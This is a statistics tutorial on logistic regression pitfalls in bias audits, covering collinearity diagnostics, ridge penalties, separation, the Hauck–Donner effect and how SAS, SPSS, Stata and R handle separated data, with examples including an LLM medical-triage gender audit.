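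| Signals in the model | AUROC on new cases |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 |
| Without coherence | 0.802 |
| Without spillover | 0.809 |
| Without coherence and spillover | 0.736 |
| Without prior tendency | 0.782 |
| Without base rate | 0.655 |

Removing both overlapping signals makes the forecasts worse, but removing only one does not. This agrees with the calculation above, which estimated their joint effect precisely but not their separate effects. On the new cases, the model without spillover did slightly better than the model without coherence, which weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion that spillover is one of the two main signals and coherence a fine correction. The gap is small compared with the standard error of about 0.027 for a single AUROC, so the safer conclusion is that reading the dataset improves the forecasts, whichever score summarises it.

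### What the ridge penalty does

For the forecaster itself, Chen and colleagues added a ridge (or L2) penalty. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(β), the software maximises

ℓ(β) − (λ/2) × (β₁² + β₂² + … + βₖ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Large coefficients now have a cost, and the cost has most influence where the log-likelihood is nearly flat. If the curvature in some direction is d, the penalty multiplies the estimate in that direction by about d/(d + λ). For two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.97, the curvature is proportional to 1.97 for raising both coefficients together and to 0.03 for raising one while lowering the other. A penalty of 0.03 on the same scale shrinks the first combination by 1.5% and the second by half.

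The published coefficients show this pattern. With the penalty, spillover's coefficient fell from 2.81 to 2.40 and coherence's moved from −0.79 to −0.50. Their sum fell by 6%, from 2.02 to 1.90, and their difference fell by 19%, from 3.60 to 2.90. Chen and colleagues refitted the final forecaster with some extra data, which may explain part of the change. When they required the coefficients to be positive or zero, coherence's became exactly zero and the AUROC was 0.802.

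A ridge penalty reduces the variance of the estimates but biases them towards zero. The ordinary standard errors and p-values no longer apply, which is why Chen and colleagues took their tests from a separate fit without a penalty. A forecaster can accept the bias, but an auditor who wants to know the size of a disparity should be more reluctant, because the penalty also shrinks the estimated disparity.

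### The other diagnostics

Chen and colleagues published an unusually full set of checks on their model. It has 143 events per variable (574 positive cases for four coefficients), far above the usual minimum of 10. The fit converged without separation. The largest Cook's distance, which measures how far the coefficients move when one row is removed, was 0.048, well below the usual warning level of 1.

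All three results are weaker than they look because the rows repeat one another. Spillover has one value per dataset, so its 2,336 entries contain at most 20 different values. Removing one row also leaves dozens of others from the same dataset, so leaving out a whole dataset at a time would be a harder test.

Cluster-robust standard errors address part of this. Clustering by dataset raised the p-value for prior tendency from 0.003 to 0.086, so the signal was no longer significant at the 5% level. The p-value for coherence stayed just below that level at 0.031, but 20 clusters are too few to rely on such a narrow margin. Significance is also a poor guide to usefulness here, since dropping prior tendency reduced accuracy on the new cases more than dropping either overlapping signal did.

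The published p-value for the base rate exaggerates the evidence, because the base rate is an average of the same outcomes that the regression is fitted to, which guarantees some association. One way to allow for this is to consider a full set of dummies for the 16 failure modes, which would fit at least as well but use 15 degrees of freedom. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the base rate was 241, far above the 5% critical value of 25 for 15 degrees of freedom, so the differences between failure modes are probably real.

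The Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts the cases into groups by predicted probability and compares the predicted number of positives in each group with the actual number. It rejected the model (p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large sample, which is plausible, but correlated rows could also inflate the statistic. The size of the errors is more informative than the test result. On the new cases, the forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points on average. In the training data, 16 of 18 groups had residuals within two standard errors of zero.

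Box–Tidwell tests found no curvature for the base rate (p = 0.62) but rejected a straight line for the other three signals (p ≤ 0.02). Chen and colleagues kept the linear terms because the forecaster must work on models stronger than any in its training data, where more flexible methods may fail. Their results support this choice. On new datasets with familiar models, flexible methods such as boosted trees reached AUROCs of up to 0.95, against 0.92 for logistic regression. On new datasets with stronger models, logistic regression reached 0.79, against 0.74 to 0.77 for the flexible methods.

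But the alternatives were random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network, all far more flexible than a spline with one or two knots. The comparison shows that a straight line forecasts better than a very flexible curve, but not whether a slightly curved line would do better still. Good forecasts also don't make the coefficients trustworthy. When two predictors are nearly identical, a linear model can fit a curve in their shared effect through the small difference between them, so some of coherence's negative coefficient may come from fitting a straight line to a curved effect.

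### Why VIFs from the raw predictors can mislead

Chen and colleagues' VIFs are also limited because the formula 1/(1 − R²) gives every row equal weight, as linear regression does. In logistic regression, the coefficient variances come from the inverse of the information matrix XᵀWX, which weights each row by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A nearly certain decision adds little information, so two predictors can be uncorrelated across the whole table but strongly correlated among the rows with the most weight.

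An invented hiring system shows how. It strongly favours applicants with a degree and strongly disfavours those with a career gap.

| Degree | Career gap | Applicants | Selection rate | Weight per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 98% | 0.0196 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 2% | 0.0196 |

Degrees and gaps are uncorrelated, so the raw VIFs are exactly 1. But most of the weight in the regression falls on applicants who have both a degree and a gap, or neither. The weighted correlation is 0.85 and the weighted VIF is 3.7, so the overlap nearly doubles the standard errors, which the raw VIFs don't show.

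The forecasting study shows slight signs of the same effect. In a linear regression, two standardised predictors with equal VIFs have equal standard errors. Here both VIFs are 16.0, but the standard errors (each coefficient divided by its z-value) are 0.39 for spillover and 0.29 for coherence. This is probably because datasets with low spillover rarely cause failures, so their rows get little weight. When the other signals are at their averages, a row one standard deviation above average on both overlapping signals has about 12 times the weight of a row one standard deviation below average on both.

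The weights matter more in some datasets than in others. García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez (2026), in *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models*, simulated logistic regressions with perfectly uncorrelated predictors and measured the overlap after weighting with the condition number. This is the square root of the ratio of a matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and it equals 1 when there is no overlap. The median was never above 1.11. But in a real dataset of 27 leukaemia patients, 9 of them in remission, the condition number without the intercept rose from 11.8 for the raw predictors to 32.4 for the weighted matrix, above the common threshold of 30. The weights therefore seem most likely to matter in small samples or when many decisions are nearly certain. Overlap after weighting is easy to check, because a VIF computed from the covariance matrix of the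 fitted coefficients already includes the weights.

### Thresholds and dropped predictors

In the forecasting study the condition number was 7.9, well below 30, while the VIFs of 16 exceeded every common threshold. Both numbers describe the same pair of signals. With only two standardised predictors, each number determines the other:

| VIF | R² | Standard error multiplied by | Condition number |
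|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 226 | 0.996 | 15.0 | 30 |

A condition number of 30 is thus a far more lenient limit than any of the usual VIF thresholds of 3, 5 and 10.

Published practice is no more consistent. García-García and colleagues reviewed 120 applications of ridge-type methods to real data, in logistic regression and related models. Eight reported no check for multicollinearity, and 11 relied only on correlations or VIFs. Five computed their diagnostic from the unweighted matrix, and another 36 did not state which matrix they used. Of the 100 that reported a condition number or something similar, 61% gave no threshold. The others mostly used 10, 30 or 100, and one paper used 30 for its first dataset and 10 for its second. The review covers only studies that cite three papers on multicollinearity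 in these models, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

García-García and colleagues recommend computing the condition number from the weighted matrix, with the intercept included and the matrix scaled so that its diagonal entries equal 1. Ordinary VIFs miss overlap with the intercept, which occurs when a predictor varies little relative to its average. Body temperature is probably an example in the leukaemia data, where including the intercept raises the weighted condition number from 32.4 to 315.1. This overlap mainly makes the intercept estimate imprecise, so it matters less to an auditor who wants to compare groups.

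No VIF threshold can show whether an estimate is precise enough, because the VIF is only one factor in the estimate's variance. A coefficient with a VIF of 10 estimated from 10,000 decisions is about as precise as one with a VIF of 1 estimated from 1,000. In the forecasting study, spillover had a VIF of 16 and a z-value of 7, while prior tendency had a VIF of 1.2 and lost its significance. An auditor learns more from the coefficient's confidence interval. Overlap among the control variables alone does not widen the interval for a group indicator, because the indicator's VIF depends only on how well the controls predict group membership.

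Dropping predictors because they have high VIFs, as many analysts do, can remove the most useful ones first. For the *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored texts on 15 rhetorical dimensions and used logistic regression to predict which of two debate arguments people found more convincing. They treat VIFs above 5 as worth attention and those above 10 as a problem, but they kept both style (VIF 27.4) and sentiment (VIF 22.6) and used a ridge penalty. In a more detailed version of the model, removing these two dimensions reduced accuracy more than removing any of the other 13.

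Their standard errors also suggest that they computed the VIFs from different data than they used in the regression. With VIFs of 27.4 for style and 1.2 for commitment, the variance of style's coefficient should be about 23 times that of commitment's. The published standard errors are 0.069 and 0.060, so it is only 1.3 times as large. Gong and colleagues fitted the regression to differences between paired arguments, but they may have computed the VIFs from the scores of single arguments. If so, the VIFs don't measure collinearity among the predictors in the regression.

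When two predictors measure nearly the same thing, as coherence and spillover do, an auditor can safely replace them with one score or report their joint effect. A confounder such as experience should stay in the model, even if the interval for gender is then too wide to support a conclusion. Dropping it would narrow the interval but bias the gender coefficient.

### An interaction with almost no women

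High VIFs can also arise when no two predictors measure the same thing. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) audited the labels on 202,599 celebrity photographs that researchers use to train and test vision models. One label records whether annotators found a face attractive, and another whether they saw it as male. Park and He sorted the images into seven clusters by appearance and regressed the attractiveness label on cluster, perceived sex and the interactions between them, which let the effect of a cluster differ between men and women.

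Cluster 6 combines facial hair, signs of ageing, a heavier build and neckties. Its indicator had a VIF of 136, and the interaction between that indicator and "male" had a VIF of 138. The interaction column is the cluster indicator multiplied by the male indicator, so the two columns differ only for women in Cluster 6, and there are hardly any. The published coefficients imply odds of 1 to 16 that such a woman has the attractive label, with a standard error of 0.390. Seven images with the label and 112 without it would produce both figures, since 7/112 is 1/16 and the square root of 1/7 + 1/112 is 0.390. The estimate therefore seems to be based on 119 images out of more than 200,000.

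The male label was one of the attributes that defined Cluster 6, so Park and He repeated the clustering without it. The corresponding cluster had 21,030 images, but only 255 were of women, and the VIFs were still 76 and 78. They stayed high because the cluster indicator and its interaction differ only for the 255 women, which makes the residual sum of squares about 255. The indicator's total sum of squares is 21,030 × (1 − 21,030/202,599), or about 18,850. Dividing the total by the residual gives 74, close to the published VIFs.

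This VIF therefore depends on the ratio of men to women in the cluster. If half the men were removed, the VIF would fall by almost half, but the standard error for women would stay the same because the men contribute nothing to it. The number of women, and especially the number with the rarer label (seven), is a better warning than the VIF.

The usual fixes don't help much either. Dropping only the interaction would force the cluster to have the same effect for men and women, which is the assumption Park and He wanted to test. They refit the model without either Cluster 6 term, and the other coefficients kept their signs and significance. As they point out, this doesn't confirm the result for Cluster 6. A ridge penalty would shrink the interaction towards zero, which would bias the result towards finding no double standard.

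The original estimate is imprecise but informative. The share of women labelled attractive falls from 75% in the reference cluster, which combines youth and makeup, to 6% in Cluster 6, while the share of men falls from 28% to 10%. The odds fall by a factor 13 times as large for women as for men, with a 95% interval from 6 to 28. The interval should probably be wider, because the collection includes several photographs of the same people and the regression treats each photograph as independent. Narrowing the interval would require more photographs of women with these features.

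## Emergency advice that never varies within a group

The estimate for women in Cluster 6 seemed to rest on seven photographs with the rarer label. Without them, there would have been no finite estimate. Groups in which one answer never appears are common in audits of language models, which may give the same answer every time someone repeats a question. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) asked three models whether a patient should go to the emergency room (ER), and 10 of the 21 rates in the results are exactly 0% or 100%.

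### One set of symptoms, seven patients

Wong wrote a message from a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Six versions described a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, and a seventh gave an age of 38 and no gender. The models had to return a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions: ER, doctor's appointment or self-care. Each model answered each version 30 times at a temperature of 0.3, a low setting that limits the randomness in its choice of words. The table gives the share of answers that recommended the ER.

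| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| No gender, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is raised pressure inside the skull without a tumour or other known cause, and it mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini named it for all 30 women aged 38 but only 8 of the 30 men. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause, although no clinician judged the answers. The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because among patients aged 25, GPT-5.4-mini named the condition for 20 women and 16 men but told 2 women and 20 men to go to the ER.

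The 30 runs measure how a model answers one text, so they are weak evidence about how it treats patients in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

### Why the coefficient has no finite value

Gemini sent 10 of the 30 men aged 38 to the ER and none of the 30 women. A logistic regression for these 60 answers has an intercept a and a coefficient b for women:

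log(p/(1−p)) = a + b × (woman)

The men's odds are 10/20, so a is log(0.5), or −0.693. If p is the predicted rate for women, their 30 answers add 30 × log(1−p) to the log-likelihood. This term is always negative and gets closer to zero as p falls. In the table, a stays at −0.693 while b decreases.

| b | Predicted rate for women | Log-likelihood | Standard error of b | Wald z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
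| 0 | 33.3% | −31.259 | 0.55 | 0 |
| −2 | 6.3% | −21.060 | 0.84 | −2.37 |
| −4 | 0.9% | −19.369 | 1.96 | −2.04 |
| −6 | 0.1% | −19.133 | 5.21 | −1.15 |
| −10 | 0.002% | −19.096 | 38.3 | −0.26 |
| −20 | 0.0000001% | −19.095 | 5,687 | −0.004 |

As b decreases, the log-likelihood rises toward −19.095 but never reaches it. Its slope with respect to b is the actual number of women sent to the ER minus the predicted number, 0 − 30p. The slope would be zero at a maximum, which requires p = 0, but a finite coefficient always gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 (Chang, 2026, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*). The slope is therefore negative at every b, so a lower b always fits better.

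Newton's method lowers the women's log-odds at every step. The change is the slope divided by the curvature, −30p/(30p(1−p)) = −1/(1−p), which is about −1 once p is small. The coefficient never converges, but the log-likelihood soon stops changing noticeably. Software that monitors the log-likelihood then stops and prints the current coefficient, sometimes with a warning.

### Complete and quasi-complete separation

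Statisticians call this problem separation. Its definition uses a score for each observation, which is a weighted sum of the observation's predictors plus a constant. Separation is complete if some choice of weights gives a positive score to every observation with outcome 1 and a negative score to every observation with outcome 0. It is quasi-complete if no weights can do this, but some weights give a score of exactly zero to some observations and a score with the correct sign to all the others.

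*On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) illustrates complete and quasi-complete separation with infections. If everyone infected is older than 25 and everyone uninfected is younger, age separates the outcomes completely. If the data also include two people aged exactly 25, one infected and one not, the separation is quasi-complete.

Gemini's answers about 38-year-olds show quasi-complete separation. A weight of −1 on "woman" gives every woman a score of −1, and Gemini sent none of the women to the ER. Every man has a score of zero, which is on the boundary, and Gemini sent some men to the ER and not others. A comparison of Gemini with Claude on 38-year-old women would show complete separation, because Gemini sent none of them to the ER and Claude sent all 30.

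Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, proved that, when no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others, finite maximum likelihood estimates exist if and only if the data have neither kind of separation. Under separation, at least one coefficient estimate is infinite, but others may be finite and usable. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, gives an example from a clinical trial at five centres, two of which had no successes with either the drug or the placebo. The estimated coefficients for those two centres are infinite, but the treatment effect has an ordinary estimate and a p-value of 0.028. An auditor may likewise still be able to estimate the effect of interest when the model's decision never varies within one group of a control variable.

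Separation also depends on which terms the model contains. If an auditor fits Gemini's answers for all three ages with one coefficient for gender and no interaction with age, every coefficient is finite, because Gemini sent some women aged 65 to the ER and not others. But this model forces the odds ratio for gender to be the same at every age, while the table shows a clear gap at 38 and none at 65. Deleting the predictor that causes the separation would be worse because, as Ghosh and colleagues note, this often removes predictors that are strongly related to the outcome.

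### Why the Wald test misses the difference

In the table of coefficients, the Wald z reaches about −2.4 and then shrinks towards zero, although the predicted gap between men and women keeps widening. This happens because the standard error grows by a larger factor than b does. The square of the standard error is 1/(30 × ⅓ × ⅔) + 1/(30p(1−p)), and the second term grows without limit as p approaches zero. Each further drop of 2 in b multiplies the standard error by about e, or 2.7. If the software stops at b = −20, the p-value is 0.997.

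If Gemini had sent two women to the ER, z would have been −2.35, and if it had sent one, −2.46 (p = 0.014). Strangely, z is almost zero with none, even though that is the strongest evidence of the three.

Walter Hauck and Allan Donner described this behaviour in 1977, and it is now called the Hauck–Donner effect. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) analyses their example, which has two groups of 100, with 25 successes in the first. As successes in the second group increase, the Wald statistic rises until there are about 91. Between 91 and 99 successes it falls from 8.1 to 5.5, while the likelihood-ratio statistic rises from 99 to 142. Yee proved that in a two-by-two table the effect requires a log odds ratio of at least 2 in absolute value, so an auditor should distrust Wald tests on coefficients larger than that. Separation, where the predictors determine the outcome perfectly,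 is the extreme case. *Mean and median bias reduction* (Kosmidis, 2022) gives an example with 100 observations and two predictors, for which R prints p-values of 0.998 for both predictors.

### Exact and likelihood-ratio tests

Fisher's exact test doesn't require estimating a coefficient. Given that 10 of the 60 answers recommended the ER, it gives the probability that all 10 would fall among the men if gender made no difference. There are 75,394,027,566 ways to choose 10 answers from 60, and in 30,045,015 of them all 10 come from the men, so the probability is 0.0004. Including the equally extreme result in which all 10 come from the women doubles the p-value to 0.0008.

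Wong used this test for all nine comparisons of men with women, so separation did not distort the published p-values. But the correction for multiple testing was lenient. Wong divided the 5% threshold by three, for the three comparisons treated as primary, which gives 0.0167. Dividing by nine, for all the comparisons, would give 0.0056. The abstract reports p < 0.001 for all three models at age 25, but the detailed results give 0.011 for Gemini, which would not be significant at the stricter threshold. The other three significant gaps would remain significant.

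The likelihood-ratio test also works under separation, because it uses the height of the log-likelihood and not the location of its peak. With gender in the model, the log-likelihood has a ceiling of −19.095. Without gender, the model fits a rate of 1/6 to both groups, and the log-likelihood is −27.034. Twice the difference is 15.9, which gives a p-value of 0.00007 under the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

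That p-value is too small because the chi-squared distribution is a large-sample approximation, and only five ER answers per group would be expected here if gender had no effect. If the true rate were 1/6 for both groups, a statistic at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.00017, more than twice the approximate p-value. Fisher's test gives a p-value that is too large because it considers only results with a total of 10 ER answers. All three figures are strong evidence of a difference, but for a result near the 5% threshold, the choice of test could change the conclusion.

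The disagreement is easier to see in confidence intervals. Under separation, the data cannot rule out an odds ratio of zero, so only the upper end of the interval is informative. For women compared with men, inverting the likelihood-ratio test gives an interval from 0 to 0.15, and inverting Fisher's test gives 0 to 0.35. An auditor can safely report that women's odds of an ER recommendation were at most about a third of men's.

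### When more runs don't fill the cell

In medical research, an empty cell is often an accident of sampling. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a study of bowel preparations in which all 239 patients who took one product had a successful examination. By the final analysis the group had 267 patients and one failure, so the coefficient became finite. The paper distinguishes this case from separation that is inherent in the process that produces the data.

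With a language model, the second explanation is often plausible. A temperature of T divides the log-odds between two possible next words by T, so a temperature of 0.3 more than triples them. Suppose a single word decided the recommendation, and at a temperature of 1 the model chose the ER for 45% of men and 20% of women. At 0.3, it would choose the ER for 34% of men and 1% of women, and there would be about a 75% chance that 30 runs for women contained no ER answer. The gender coefficient would grow from −1.19 to −3.95 with the same model and patients. This example is simplified, since real answers contain many words, including a diagnosis, but it shows how an odds ratio from repeated runs can depend heavily on a setting the auditor chose.

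Models vary in how often they change their answers when a question is repeated. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that repeating a bias audit changed 0.52% of 1.19 million matched decisions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five decision models made the same choice in all 50 repeated pairs, and the fifth did so in 96%. The models in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) were less stable, making their most common choice in 73% to 99% of repetitions. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. They recommend measuring this instability before interpreting any difference between patients.

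An all-zero cell can't show whether the true rate is zero or just low. If n independent runs contain no ER answers, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Chang uses this standard formula to argue that such data can support the claim that the rate is below some bound, but never that it is zero. For 30 runs the bound is 9.5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 runs, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the model's probability of an ER answer is one in a million, any practical number of runs will almost certainly produce no ER answers.

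Running the model until one woman goes to the ER is also a poor plan, because the sample then always ends with an answer that goes against the pattern, which biases the estimate towards no effect. In simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, collecting data until separation disappeared required up to 11.8 times the original sample on average. They recommend Firth's correction, which penalises the likelihood slightly and keeps the estimate finite.

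More runs make the rate for this one message more precise, but they don't show whether the gap extends to other symptoms and wordings. For most audits, 10 versions of the message that vary both, with 30 runs each, would be more useful than one version with 300 runs.

### Extreme cells that are not empty

Claude sent 29 of 30 men aged 25 to the ER and 2 of 30 women. Both outcomes occur in both groups, so the data have no separation and the estimated odds ratio is finite. The odds of being sent to the ER are 29 for men and 1/14 for women, which gives an odds ratio of 406 for men relative to women, with a 95% Wald interval from 35 to 4,733. This estimate is sensitive to a single response. If one more man had received other advice, the odds ratio would have fallen to 196, while the difference in rates would have fallen only from 90 to 87 percentage points.

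The Hauck–Donner effect is already present here. The Wald z is 4.79, but it would rise to 5.10 with 28 men instead of 29, even though the gap would be smaller. The square of 4.79 is 23, far below the likelihood-ratio statistic of 60. Nobody would miss a difference this large, but a program that ranks effects by their Wald statistics could put them in the wrong order.

### The case for reporting rates

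Some statisticians would avoid these problems by not using logistic regression when the experimenter controls the attribute. Freedman (2008) argues in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* that random assignment justifies comparing the groups' rates but gives no reason to believe the logistic equation, and offers the slogan "Cross-tabulation before regression". Differences in rates also avoid the non-collapsibility of odds ratios, which Matthews and Badi (2014) analyse for clinical trials in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*.

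For 38-year-olds, Gemini's difference is 33 percentage points. Its confidence interval, built from Wilson intervals because they remain sensible at 0% and 100%, runs from 15 to 51 points. Readers can understand the difference without knowing what odds are, and both it and its interval can be calculated despite the empty cell.

The linear probability model extends the idea to several predictors. It is an ordinary linear regression of a yes-or-no outcome, so each coefficient is a difference in probability. Gomila (2021), in *Logistic or linear?*, recommends it for experiments in psychology, and Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends it for randomised trials. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) lists two drawbacks: the errors have unequal variance, which robust standard errors can handle, and predictions can fall below 0 or above 1.

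The second drawback appears in Claude's answers, where a linear probability model with age and gender but no interaction predicts that Claude sends 115% of 38-year-old men to the ER. Its gender coefficient of −30 points is the correct average of the gaps at the three ages (90, 0 and 0 points) but matches none of them. Adding the interactions makes every prediction equal to the observed rate. That works for six groups, but not for an audit like Hoffmann and colleagues', which has thousands of combinations of attributes.

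A logistic regression with the same terms would instead estimate the gender coefficient entirely from Claude's answers for the 25-year-olds, because ages at which every answer is the same carry no information about the odds ratio. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) discusses keeping groups with identical answers as a possible reason for choosing a linear model. An auditor who wants the average gap over all the cases should keep these groups.

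The linear model also has trouble with empty cells. Claude sent every man and every woman aged 38 to the ER, so a linear regression on those 60 answers has no residual variation and gives a difference of 0 with a standard error of 0. This suggests complete certainty after only 30 runs per group, whereas Wilson intervals give a range for the difference of about 11 points in either direction.

Gelman (2020), in *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes*, disagrees with Gomila and prefers logistic regression, especially when data are sparse, but converts its results into average differences in probability. Freedman proposes a similar conversion and shows that, in a randomised experiment, it gives the right answer in large samples even if the logistic equation is wrong. The conversion also works under separation, because as b falls towards minus infinity, the predicted rate for women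 approaches 0% and the difference approaches 33 percentage points. The difference can therefore still be estimated when the coefficient is infinite, although its interval needs a method that allows for the empty cell.

For a design as small as Wong's, the table of rates with Wilson intervals and exact tests is enough. Logistic regression is more useful when an audit varies many attributes or includes numeric ones. Neither approach can recover a difference hidden by a ceiling effect. All three models recommended the ER for at least 90% of 65-year-olds, so these symptoms could not reveal a tendency to take older women less seriously. Milder symptoms, for which the models recommend the ER about half the time, would make such a tendency easier to detect and would leave fewer cells empty.

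## One separated dataset in several statistics packages

An auditor can spot an empty cell in a table of six groups, but in a regression with dozens of predictors, most auditors rely on the software to find it, and statistics packages differ widely in whether they detect it. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) compares the main packages and introduces a new one that tests for separation. Its first example comes from a survey about a lake, but an audit of an AI system could produce the same output.

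### Trips to a lake

The survey asked 659 people whether they had visited Lake Somerville in Texas. The predictors are the cost of going there, the cost of going to another lake, and whether the person paid Lake Somerville's annual user fee. Everyone who paid the fee made a trip, so the data are quasi-completely separated and the fee has no finite coefficient.

R's standard function for logistic regression, glm, stopped after 15 iterations and printed a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, with a standard error of 603. The odds ratio is 8.7 million and the p-value is 0.98. R gave no warning. An analyst who goes by p-values would drop the fee from the model, although it predicts a trip perfectly. The confidence interval has a lower limit of −25.6 and a missing value for its upper limit. At that lower limit, a fee payer who faced equal costs for both lakes would have a less than one in 100 billion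 chance of making a trip.

Rusch and colleagues then refitted the model with a log link, which models the logarithm of p instead of the log-odds. This makes each exponentiated coefficient a ratio of rates, like the one in New York City's hiring law. The coefficient for the fee was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, so fee payers seem about twice as likely to make a trip. The only signs of trouble were 30 warnings, including one that the algorithm had not converged after 25 iterations. R shows these warnings during fitting but does not store them with the model, so a colleague who opens the saved result sees only a table in which nothing looks wrong.

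With a log link, the fee's coefficient can rise only until the predicted probability for some fee payer reaches 1, so it can't be infinite, and fee payers with other travel costs may stay below 1. The predicted probability of 0.80 for one fee payer therefore may not be clearly too low, as Rusch and colleagues call it because perfect prediction is possible. The estimate of 0.72 is unreliable because the algorithm stopped before finding the maximum. Rusch and colleagues note that with some links, the estimate can exist despite separation. The change log on R-universe for detectseparation, an R package that tests for separation, likewise lists a different method for log links than for logit links.

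### When an optimiser stops

On separated data, Newton's method never converges to a final coefficient, so the stopping rule determines which value the software prints. R's glm stops when the deviance, which is minus twice the log-likelihood, changes by less than about one part in 100 million. The deviance in the lake model is 724, so glm stops when the change is less than about 7.2 millionths.

The published standard error is enough to reconstruct the last iterations. The fee payers' total weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, and their share of the deviance is about twice that weight. Each iteration raises their log-odds by about 1, which divides their share of the deviance by about e, or 2.72.

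| Iteration | Coefficient | Fee payers' share of the deviance (millionths) | Change in this iteration (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13.98 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| 14 | 14.98 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 15.98 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The change first falls below 7.2 millionths at iteration 15, where R stopped. With the same data and a limit 10,000 times stricter, R would have continued to iteration 24 and printed a coefficient of about 25, a standard error of about 54,000 and an odds ratio of about 71 billion.

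Some software monitors the slope of the log-likelihood instead, but the slope shrinks at the same rate. Only a rule that requires the coefficients to settle would keep the optimiser running. The *Pitfalls* page in the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, warns that convergence criteria can falsely indicate convergence when the objective has settled and the parameters have not. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis (2024), in *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets*, describe the finite estimates that software prints for separated data as artefacts of an optimiser that stopped early. "Converged" means that the optimiser met its stopping rule, which can happen when the log-likelihood has flattened but the coefficients are still growing towards infinity.

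### What SAS, SPSS, Stata and R check

UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic regression* analyzes the same ten rows in four packages. The outcome is 0 whenever the predictor x₁ is below 3 and 1 whenever it is above 3. The three rows with x₁ = 3 include both outcomes. A second predictor, x₂, is not involved in the separation.

| Package | Coefficient of x₁ | Standard error | p-value | Message |
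|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 6.97 | 21.5 | 0.75 | Quasi-complete separation detected |
| SPSS | 17.92 | 5,140 | 0.997 | Maximum number of iterations reached |
| R | 19.18 | 5,837 | 0.997 | Fitted probabilities numerically 0 or 1 |
| Stata | omitted | – | – | x₁ dropped and 7 rows not used |

The SAS and R fits are almost equally good, with deviances of 3.784 and 3.779, but the odds ratio for x₁ is about 1,065 in SAS and 213 million in R. All four packages give the correct maximum likelihood estimate for x₂, a coefficient of −0.121 with a standard error of 0.610. A companion page, UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression*, lists the versions as SAS 9.2, SPSS 18, Stata 11 and R 2.11.1. These date from around 2010, so current versions may behave differently.

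The messages differ because the packages test for different things. According to Rusch and colleagues, SAS assumes there is no separation if the fit converges within eight iterations. After eight iterations, it checks the predicted probabilities. If every row has a probability of at least 0.999 for some outcome, SAS reports complete separation. If only some rows reach 0.95, it also checks the standard errors, but Rusch and colleagues could not find the threshold it uses. The documentation of a related routine, SAS's *Regression Action Set*, does give a threshold. The routine standardises the predictors and reports quasi-complete separation if the variance of any coefficient exceeds 5,000. The documentation describes this check as less foolproof than the one for complete separation. An older SAS manual adds that weighting the observations turns the check off, so an auditor who weights invented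 applicants to resemble a real pool could get no warning.

SPSS checks for probabilities above 0.99 together with an information matrix that it can't invert. In the ten-row example, it printed only that it had run out of iterations, so the user had to work out why.

Stata tests for separation before it fits the model. If it finds any, it drops the predictor and the rows whose outcome that predictor perfectly determines, and prints a note. The other estimates remain correct, but the dropped predictor may be the one an auditor is studying. With Gemini's emergency advice to 38-year-olds, Stata would drop the gender indicator and all 30 women, so the results table would have no estimate for gender. In *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2026) favour setting separated rows aside, but say that packages that do so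 by default are generally not good at detecting them. They also warn that ignoring separation can lead software to converge to wrong values, and quote Geyer's remark that "no one knows how much applied statistics is garbage because of this".

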